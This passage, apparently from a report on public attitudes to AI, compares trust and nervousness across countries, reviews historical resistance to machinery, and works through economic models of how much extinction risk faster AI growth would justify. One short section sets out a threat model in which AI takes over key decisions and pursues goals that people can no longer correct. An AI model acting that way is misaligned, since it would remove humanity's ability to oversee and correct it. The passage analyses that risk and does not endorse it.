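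On this account, trust underlies several of the other explanations. People who distrust those in charge will expect more harm from AI and dismiss reassuring forecasts and promises of compensation.

### Trust in governments and companies

Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI. That was the lowest share among the 30 countries with figures. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was highest at 81%. The figures come from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in March and April 2025. Across all the countries, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 79% thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

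If trust shapes acceptance, people who trust regulators should be more positive about AI than others in the same country. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew report on 25 countries, found that in 19 of them, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it effectively than people who were more concerned than excited. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points in Indonesia to 35 in Greece, where 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group trusted their country to regulate AI effectively.

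Trust also depends on who is in power. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country's ability to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it in March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office. This may help explain why Republicans were warier of AI than Democrats under Joe Biden, and why Democrats are warier now. But this is one reversal in one country, and much else changed in those years.

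Excitement about AI could also make people trust regulators more, rather than the other way round. People who were excited about AI also tended to have more trust in the European Union, the United States and China as regulators, which looks more like general optimism than a judgement about their own government. People also trust a regulator more when they have a favourable view of it overall. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

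Experiments can separate cause from effect. In the seven-country experiment on AI rules, whether a proposal came from the government or from technology firms affected participants' choices about a quarter as much as whether it aimed at safety. But this is an average, and opposite preferences can cancel out. If half the participants trusted the government and chose its proposals, and the other half trusted companies and chose theirs, the average effect would be zero even though trust decided every choice.

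Country rankings of trust are less reliable than the gap between 31% and 81% suggests. Ipsos and Pew asked similar questions in the same few months and got very different answers.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 44% |
| Hungary | 33% | 56% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% |
| Germany | 49% | 70% |
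| Argentina | 61% | 33% |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| Mexico | 67% | 50% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the two measures of trust correlate at only about 0.3. Argentines were 21 points more trusting than Canadians in one survey and 31 points less trusting in the other. In Pew's survey, Greeks, Argentines, Brazilians, Italians and Japanese all trusted their own country less than Americans trusted theirs. The wording may explain part of the difference between the surveys, since a person who dislikes the present government can still have confidence in the country's courts and agencies. The samples also differed, because outside the United States and Australia Pew interviewed people by phone or face to face, which reaches people who don't join online panels.

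Even so, Pew's figures give the trust explanation some support. In countries where more people trusted their own country to regulate AI, fewer people tended to be mainly concerned about it, with a correlation of about −0.5. Australia and Japan are clear exceptions. In Australia, 65% trusted their country to regulate AI, yet 49% were mainly concerned. In Japan, 41% trusted their country, yet only 28% were mainly concerned.

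### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the American public. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. The table shows the share who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Area | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
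| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Similarly, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. The public is more worried even though it expects less change. In separate forecasts that Stanford HAI reports, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

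Trust could explain this. Experts know the people who build AI and may have more faith that they will fix its problems. Trust could also explain why experts are about as gloomy as everyone else on elections, where much of the danger comes from people who misuse AI, whom experts have no special reason to trust. But experts also know more about the technology, and many earn their living from it, so they are better placed to gain. Pew's comparison can't separate these explanations.

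*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic experts about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random selection for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts' overall judgements depended about three times as strongly on the benefits as on the risks, while the public gave risks much more weight than the experts did.

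An expert who trusts engineers to deal with a risk has less reason to count it against the technology. Loss aversion would produce the same difference between experts and the public if experts feel they have less to lose. The experts also distinguished more sharply between good and bad uses of AI, while the public was about equally concerned about nearly all of them. People who know little about a use may be falling back on their feelings about AI in general, or about the people in charge of it. But the survey took place in early 2023, when most people had little experience with chatbots.

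### Excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

For its AI Monitor 2026, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April. It asked whether products and services that use AI made them excited and, in a separate question, nervous. The table also shows the 2025 figures for trust in government. The AI Index gives no trust figure for China.

| Country | Excited, 2026 | Nervous, 2026 | Trust government to regulate AI, 2025 |
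|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | n/a |
| India | 79% | 63% | 65% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | 49% |
| Sweden | 36% | 57% | 46% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 31% |

People can be both excited and nervous about AI, or neither. The two Indian figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents there were both. In Germany they add up to 78%, so at least 22% reported neither. The feelings can also change separately. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points, and the share who were excited rose by 2.

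In this table, trust tracks excitement but not nervousness. The four countries with a trust figure rank in the same order on trust and excitement, though Germany, Sweden and the United States are within four points of each other on excitement. India is as nervous as the United States, although the share of people who trust their government is twice as high in India.

The protection explanation fits the data on nervousness better. Germany has a much stronger safety net than the United States, and Germans are 23 points less likely to be nervous. Indians, who mostly lack unemployment insurance, are as nervous as Americans. But Swedes, who have one of the world's most generous welfare states, are only 7 points less likely to be nervous than Americans, and the Chinese are the least nervous of the five even though China's social spending is much lower than that of most rich countries.

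Social protection doesn't explain excitement at all. Germans and Swedes are hardly more excited than Americans, and people in the two countries with the weakest protection are by far the most excited. This doesn't fit easily with the earlier comparison of more than 50 countries, which found people in generous welfare states more favourable to technology. Protection may reduce people's fear of loss without giving them anything to look forward to, which could reconcile the two findings.

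Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found that Americans were the most likely of all the nationalities surveyed to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons, like Americans, were more nervous and less excited about AI. All three countries have public health systems, so people there don't lose their health cover with their job. The weak American safety net can therefore explain at most part of the pessimism. Distrust is another possible explanation, since all four countries are below average on Ipsos's measure of trust in government, but Canada, Australia and Britain are above the median on Pew's measure.

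The Indian figures need particular care. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Only 16% were more excited than concerned, compared with 22% in Sweden. Pew made people weigh the two feelings against each other, which explains some of the contrast with Ipsos's 79%. But Ipsos's online survey also misses many of the Indians who have never heard of AI, and its respondents may be those with the most to gain from it.

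### Something to defend

Ipsos suggests that people in some countries are defending their current position, while people in others hope to change theirs. Loss aversion could explain why this would matter, because a person in a fast-growing economy may have little chance of ending up worse off than today.

Suppose a worker weighs losses from her present income twice as heavily as gains, and AI has an even chance of raising or lowering her income by $5,000 compared with what she would earn without it. If her income would otherwise stay the same, she will reject AI, because the possible loss outweighs the equal gain. Now suppose her income would rise by $5,000 without AI. With AI, it would either rise by $10,000 or stay the same. Neither outcome is a loss from her present income, so she is indifferent between having AI and not having it.

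This argument works only if people compare the future with what they have today. A worker who already counts on the $5,000 rise will see missing out on it as a loss and be as wary as the worker whose pay is flat. The argument also explains the excitement in India and China better than it explains why 63% of Indians are nervous.

Ipsos found that high earners were the least nervous, although a similar argument about individuals would predict that they are the most nervous because they have the most to defend. A pattern found across countries therefore need not hold for individuals.

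### Democracy and acceptance

Acceptance of AI tends to be lower in more democratic countries. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) matched an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries to the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the survey from November 2024 to January 2025. It asked people whether they accepted the use of AI, thought AI systems were trustworthy, and were willing to rely on them.

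The table shows how much lower each average was, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a country with a democracy score five points higher. Five points is roughly the difference between a hybrid regime, which mixes democratic and authoritarian features, and a full democracy. The population controls include age, sex, education and national income per person. AI literacy covers people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and any AI training they have had.

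| Outcome | No controls | Population controls | AI literacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Trustworthiness of AI | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Trust in AI | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Most of the original difference is therefore associated with other differences between the countries. With both sets of controls, a country one standard deviation more democratic scored 0.17 to 0.3 standard deviations lower on the three measures, and the result for trust was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A model with this many controls is also fragile with only 47 countries.

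Differences in democracy may help explain why people in emerging economies are keener on AI than people in advanced ones. Taking democracy into account reduced the gap by 35% to 40%. Kiss and Rosa-García offer three possible reasons. People who are used to officials making decisions without explaining them may object less to a machine whose decisions can't be explained. They may have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the system they live under because it is theirs.

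Trust in government could also affect attitudes to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García cite research on 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than people in full democracies did, and they had a more positive attitude to AI. If democracy teaches people to question those in power, a wary public may be a sign that democracy is working. But the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI products.

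Some people under authoritarian rule may not answer freely. Saying you distrust AI is safer than saying you distrust the government, but where the government promotes AI, criticising it may feel like criticising the government. Kiss and Rosa-García still found the link after leaving out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so fear of answering honestly in those four countries can't account for all of it. People in other countries may hold back too. They also got similar results with democracy scores from 2017, which makes it unlikely that recent AI caused the pattern by weakening democracy.

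Researchers could check for dishonest answers with a list experiment. Half the participants would see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half would do the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "AI is developing too fast". If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about half of people must agree with the fifth, although nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 20% agreed with it when asked directly, many people would be hiding their opinion.

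### National uncertainty avoidance

Culture may also help explain the differences between countries. The best-known measure of how cultures deal with the unknown is the uncertainty avoidance index of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. He defined uncertainty avoidance as how far members of a culture feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. He built the index from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, using questions about how often they felt nervous at work, whether employees should ever break company rules, and how long they planned to stay with the company. Wilczek (2025) adopts Hofstede's definition and argues that national culture can affect how risky people find AI and how they want it regulated.

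The index therefore measures something quite different from uncertainty aversion. An anxious employee who follows every rule might still happily bet on Ellsberg's urn with unknown odds. A high national score shows that nervousness and attachment to rules are common in a country, but nobody in the surveys chose between known and unknown odds.

Researchers have found only weak links between the index and opinions about AI. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch in November 2022. Tweets from countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were slightly less likely to be positive. Their estimate implies that a large difference of 50 points on the index lowers the odds of a positive tweet, compared with a neutral one, by about 10%. That would reduce a 31% share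 of positive tweets to about 29%. Uncertainty avoidance had no clear relationship with negative tweets. The sample is also limited, because people who tweet about a new chatbot are not very typical of their countries.

Other evidence points the same way but bears less directly on public acceptance. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2026), a paper about university computing courses, cites earlier research in which students from countries with high uncertainty avoidance were more likely to see the use of generative AI as dishonest. That may reflect respect for rules more than fear of AI. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues compared Hofstede's scores with a 2024 index of governments' readiness to use AI, and found that countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were less ready. But readiness also depends on money and skills, and the public may be enthusiastic about AI even where the government is hesitant.

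The index poorly predicts one of the largest gaps in the Ipsos survey. Germany scores higher on the index than the United States, yet Americans are far more nervous about AI.

### What country averages can hide

A pattern across countries can be the opposite of the pattern within each country. In both of these imaginary countries, people who trust the government are 20 points more likely to accept AI than people who don't.

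| | Share who trust the government | Acceptance among those who trust | Acceptance among those who don't | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Country B | 30% | 80% | 60% | 66% |

Something other than distrust, such as faster growth, makes everyone in country B more willing to accept AI. A researcher who saw only the first and last columns might wrongly conclude that distrust makes people accept it.

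*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people in countries where they trust each other less tend to trust AI more. Its explanation is that AI can stand in for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy. Someone who expects an official to ask for a bribe might well prefer a machine. But country averages don't show whether the people who distrust officials are the ones who trust AI.

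In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) compared individuals within countries. They used the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. About 57% of those who gave an opinion said it was good. The best predictor was a belief that science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in every country. Trust was a less consistent predictor. In some groups, people with more confidence in institutions viewed AI more favourably. But once the researchers accounted for people's other answers, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could predict a slightly less favourable view. If trust in those in charge decided people's opinions, it should have predicted them more strongly and consistently.

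Their results also show a pattern across countries that differs from the pattern among individuals. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco formed the group of countries with the least faith in science and technology, but also had the largest share of favourable views of AI, at 66%. In most other places, people with more faith in science viewed AI more favourably. The figure may be high partly because many people in these four countries had not heard of AI and so gave no opinion.

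Rauchfleisch and colleagues found a similar reversal. Earlier research had found that individualistic people were more positive about AI, so they expected the same of individualistic countries, but tweets from those countries were more negative. Hofstede held that his scores describe whole societies, so they can't show that an anxious German opposes AI, let alone that she opposes it because she is anxious.

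Most disagreement about AI is between people with similar values and social positions. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their respondents into 11 such groups, including secular liberals and religious traditionalists. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and differences between groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in individual opinion.

*Who lets AI take over?* (2026) found that willingness to hand socially important roles to AI still differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries among people with similar attitudes and characteristics. Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether a model built on 23 countries could predict opinion in the one left out. Given one person with a favourable view and one without, the model correctly identified the favourable one about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.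 In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was right less than 55% of the time, so the factors that lead people to welcome AI there are largely different from those elsewhere.

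## Whether public caution is reasonable

The reasons covered so far explain why people might want AI slowed, but not whether they are right to want it. On one view, the public tends to hold back changes that would benefit it. On the opposing view, rapid AI development is a gamble with everyone's lives, and a sensible person would refuse that gamble at the odds many experts give.

### The cost of holding back

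Machinery has made people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) notes that output per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870. American living standards are now about 50 times higher than those in the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most people in history did.

Small differences in growth rates compound over long periods. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 150 years becomes about 19 times richer, while one that grows by 1% becomes about 4.5 times richer. Most of the people left poorer by the slower growth would not have been born when the decisions that caused it were made, so they could not have objected.

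The economic historian Joel Mokyr has long argued that people with a stake in existing methods organise against new ones, and that progress can stall where they win. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest. In his account, Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with the inventors and used troops against workers who broke machines.

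Status quo bias makes the harm done by delaying a technology easy to overlook. A worker who loses her job to a machine knows what she has lost and can protest, but someone who dies of an illness can't know that they would have survived if a treatment had arrived ten years sooner.

### The threshing machine riots

People who protested against machines often had good reasons. Economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth count 3,000 riots in the English countryside between the summers of 1830 and 1832, in a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Farm labourers burned down farmhouses and sent landlords threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing". Above all, they destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from the stalk.

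Threshing by hand had been the main winter work in the countryside. According to Conversable Economist, a machine driven by horses or water could do in weeks the threshing that had kept labourers busy for months.

Historians had also blamed the riots on bad weather, failings in poor relief, and enclosure, which turned common land into private farms. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines were a cause. They used newspaper advertisements for farms to work out where farmers had used the machines, and found more riots in places with more machines.

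That alone does not show that machines caused riots. Farmers may have bought machines where they were already on bad terms with their labourers, or avoided them where they feared an attack. To isolate the machines' effect, the researchers used soil type, which neither riots nor bad labour relations could have changed. Farmers on heavy soil had more reason to buy a machine because heavy soil suits wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful.

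As an invented example, suppose 30% of parishes with heavy soil had a machine and 14% had a riot, compared with 10% and 8% of parishes with light soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, the 20-point difference in machines caused the 6-point difference in riots, so getting a machine raised a parish's chance of a riot by 30 points (6 divided by 20). The method would mislead if heavy soil led to riots in some other way, for instance because wheat farms had less winter work even without machines.

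With this method, Caprettini and Voth found that the machines were an important cause of the riots. Their summary also links the machines to higher unemployment. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and the machines led to more rioting where enclosure had already made people poor. This fits the argument that people resist change when they have no protection against loss. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs.

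The riots also give some support to people who worry about the harm resistance can do. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and that patenting slowed too. The summary of the published article does not mention this result. Even if it is right, other areas may have gained some of the lost innovation, since inventors could take their ideas elsewhere.

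Wages across Britain were slow to benefit from machinery. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker grew during the first four decades of the nineteenth century while real wages stagnated. A labourer who was 25 in 1800 would have been 65 by the end of that period, so he could have been right that machines would do nothing for him in his working life, even though they made his great-grandchildren much better off.

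The history of machinery is a poor guide to the worst that AI could do. Nobody thought a threshing machine might kill everyone, and history can't include a technology that did, because no one would have survived to record it. People can learn from a mistake if they can undo it, but Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that slower adoption of a powerful new technology can be best when some of the harm is irreversible.

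### How much risk is worth taking

Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. To answer this, he needs to compare the value of being alive with the value of being richer.

Economists estimate the value of life from what people give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

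In a one-off version of the problem, a year at today's average consumption has a utility of 6 and death has a utility of 0. AI will either make everyone permanently richer or, with probability p, kill everyone at once. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) times the new utility of a year of life is at least 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (6 ÷ the new utility).

With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.69, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.69, or 10.4%. A tenfold increase in consumption raises utility to 8.30 and the highest acceptable risk to 27.7%.

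Curvature measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer, and people whose utility has greater curvature are more averse to risk. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

| If AI goes well, consumption | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
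|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| rises tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| rises without limit | any risk below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Greater risk aversion limits how much wealth can improve a life, and so limits the risk worth taking to get it. With a curvature of 2, the first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to utility, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125. The total gain never exceeds 1, however many doublings follow. A person who takes the gamble stakes 6 units of utility to win at most 1, so she should refuse if the chance of losing is more than one in seven.

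With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds 0.69 to utility, so a large enough fortune can justify any risk of death short of certainty. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that many economists assume utility has a curvature above 1.

People who have less should accept more risk. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 16.7% to double their consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 3.7%. This could help explain why Indians are more excited about AI than Americans, though by itself it can't explain why high earners are the least nervous.

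### When to stop, and what longer lives change

In Jones's simple model, society decides how long to use a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so AI is worth using. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

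With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after only four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever the curvature, because the first year's risk amounts to a 12% loss, which outweighs the 10% gain. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, but the decision still depends on a difference in risk that no expert can measure.

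In Jones's fuller model, the risk occurs once, when people adopt AI. The model also accounts for the 2% yearly growth they would have had without AI, and it gives less weight to later years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last column, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
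|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For a curvature of 2, the highest risk worth taking for infinite wealth is 7.1%, half the 14.3% in the one-off version, because people who would have become richer anyway gain less from AI.

The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk because extra years do not lose value as extra money does. If consumption stays the same, a second hundred years is as good as the first, so someone who weighted all years equally would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death to live twice as long. The figures in the table are lower mainly because the extra years come late and Jones discounts them. Even so, a cautious person who would refuse a 5% risk for enormous wealth might accept a 25% risk for a much longer life.

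Much of the disagreement about whether caution is reasonable may therefore be about how much AI would improve medicine. Halving the death rate is a very large assumption, and narrower, safer forms of AI could also provide some of the medical benefits.

### The economics of p(doom)

A newer model supports much more caution. P(doom) is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) breaks this probability into steps. In this model, AI would have to become better than people at all economically valuable work and take over the key decisions. Disaster would then follow if its goals conflicted with human flourishing from the start, or if they went wrong later and nobody could correct them.

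If each of these has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of disaster from the start is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance of a later disaster is half that, or 6.25%, so p(doom) is about 19% in total. Growiec and Prettner list estimates by well-known people that range from below 0.01% to above 95%.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone should tolerate if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. In their preferred case, with a utility curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should tolerate a risk of 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the tolerable risk is 45%.

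The 0.28% depends heavily on how bad they assume poverty is. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum, so a person living on roughly a dollar a year would still be slightly better off than dead. On that scale, people today are already almost as well off as anyone could ever be, so AI could improve their lives very little.

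The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, the planner would tolerate a risk of about 16%. Jones's figure is better supported because it comes from how people behave when they face small risks, but nobody knows whether it holds for a 10% chance of death.

Growiec and Prettner's argument for spending more on safety is more convincing. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the share would still be about 80%. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound if consumption grows by 30% a year, because people who gave up seven-eighths of it would be back at today's level in about seven years. They point out that spending on AI safety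 is close to zero as a share of the world economy.

### What risk the public says it would accept

Few surveys have asked the public how much risk of catastrophe it would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one such survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

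Refusing a 1% risk is far more cautious than Jones's model implies. If someone cares only about her own years of life and values each equally, she should accept up to a one-in-three risk of immediate death to have 60 years left instead of 40. People who refuse a 1% risk may not believe in the benefits, or may think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. Some may reject any question about trading a risk of catastrophe for benefits.

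In the same survey, 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the one-off model provides a way to test whether they are right. For a person with 40 years left and a curvature of 2, whose consumption AI would double, using AI now is worth as much as 41.2 years at today's living standard. Waiting is worth 42.3 years, so she should wait.

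She should also wait if her utility is logarithmic, or if AI would raise her consumption tenfold, but not if both are true. If AI would also double the years she has left when it arrives, she should want it now in all of these cases, because waiting would mean ten fewer years of extra life.

Jones accepts that delaying AI may be best while researchers can still make it safer. An extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, looks at such pauses. Its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

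Most of Noetel's respondents would even support a 50-year delay. The person with 40 years left would die before the delay ended, so she would have 40 years at today's living standard. If she thought only of herself, she would prefer to take the 5% risk now, which is worth 41.2 years to her. People who support such a long delay are probably thinking of later generations, or don't expect AI to do them much good.

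Noetel also reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Few respondents probably had that figure in mind, so the result shows that they want AI to be very safe, but not how much they would give up for it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. But a passenger gains little from one flight, and patients with a fatal illness sometimes choose operations that dangerous.

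Surveys also use the word "catastrophe" for very different events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. Their definition of catastrophe includes events far less severe than extinction, so Jones's limits do not apply to those figures.

It is also unclear how seriously people take these questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Some may think politicians can do nothing about the risk, but people who really expected to die would probably rank AI higher.

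### Who gains, who comes later and who decides

In the models, everyone gets the same gain and faces the same risk. Suppose instead that AI triples the consumption of half the population and does nothing for the other half, so that average consumption still doubles. People who would gain nothing should accept no risk. If nobody knew in advance which half they would be in, a person with a curvature of 2 would accept a risk of up to 5.3%, compared with 7.7% if everyone shared the gains equally. Sharing the gains more widely would therefore make a somewhat larger risk worth taking.

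Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this feeling: a person who takes a deadly risk alone may leave children behind, but extinction would kill the children too.

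The one-off version counts only people alive today, while Jones's fuller model includes future generations but discounts them. Giving them more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that is given more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too.

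The last figure partly reflects Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives also make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. Future people, who have the most to lose, have no say in whether such risks are taken.

The models do not include consent. Surgical patients can each accept or refuse an operation without deciding for anyone else. With AI, people who would refuse a 1% risk and people who would accept a 10% risk will all face whatever risk the developers take. Even someone who would have accepted that risk can reasonably object that nobody asked her. People also tend to tolerate less risk from hazards they did not choose.

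Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these people are unusually willing to take such risks, and that competition may push them further. These decision-makers may also expect to gain more from AI. In the one-off version with logarithmic utility, a person who expects AI to raise her consumption a hundredfold would accept a 43% risk of extinction, while one who expects it to double would accept 10%. If the first person runs an AI company, her decision exposes the second to the higher risk too.

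## Whether information and experience change minds

Many expect that people will accept AI once they know it better. Most people know little about it. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked adults in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Only 24% correctly answered that chatbots use prediction techniques, fewer than the one in three who would have been right by guessing at random among the three options. About two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

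Learning more about AI could change how much a person likes it, how much she fears for her job, or what she wants the government to do, and one can change without the others. A bookkeeper may find that AI saves her an hour a day and conclude that her employer will soon need fewer bookkeepers. She could then want the government to tax AI, improve unemployment benefits, offer free training or do nothing.

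### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The best evidence that experience makes people more positive comes from a British experiment. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 working-age adults three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers randomly assigned 504 participants to use ChatGPT and 537 to work without it. The median time to complete the survey was 28 minutes. All participants already had a ChatGPT account, but only 30% used it at least once a week and 23% said they never used it.

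The researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that using AI would make people more negative about it and more afraid of losing their jobs. Instead, people who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products do more good than harm. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Of the questions in the experiment, the one about limits was the closest to a question about the speed of adoption.

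People who used ChatGPT were no more likely than those who worked without it to expect to lose their job within five years, whether to technology or to someone with better technical skills. The experiment can rule out a large rise in fear, but only about one in ten people expected to lose their job to someone more skilled, and with a sample of this size the researchers could easily have missed a change of less than about 5 percentage points. Men and women may also have reacted differently. Among women, 7% of those who used ChatGPT expected to lose their job to a more skilled person, compared with 13% of those who worked without it. Among men, the figures were 10% and 8%.

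Using ChatGPT also made people more supportive of government training for everyone who wants to improve their skills, though the increase came entirely from men. The researchers first described this as greater support for progressive social policy in general, and participants who used ChatGPT did place themselves further to the left. But the evidence of greater support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs was borderline. *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), the journal version, claims only that support rose for "activating" policies, which help people to find or keep work.

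Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who used ChatGPT felt safe themselves but worried about others who might lose out. They had not predicted this, and a simpler explanation may be that people who have just found a tool useful think everyone should learn to use it. In the OECD survey, training was also more popular among people who thought their jobs were safe from AI.

The experiment measured people's views minutes after they used ChatGPT, so the change may not have lasted. When Battiston and colleagues had people read political messages about AI, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared a couple of months later. Using a tool may leave a stronger impression than reading a message, but the British researchers did not measure people's views again later.

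### Workers who use AI every week

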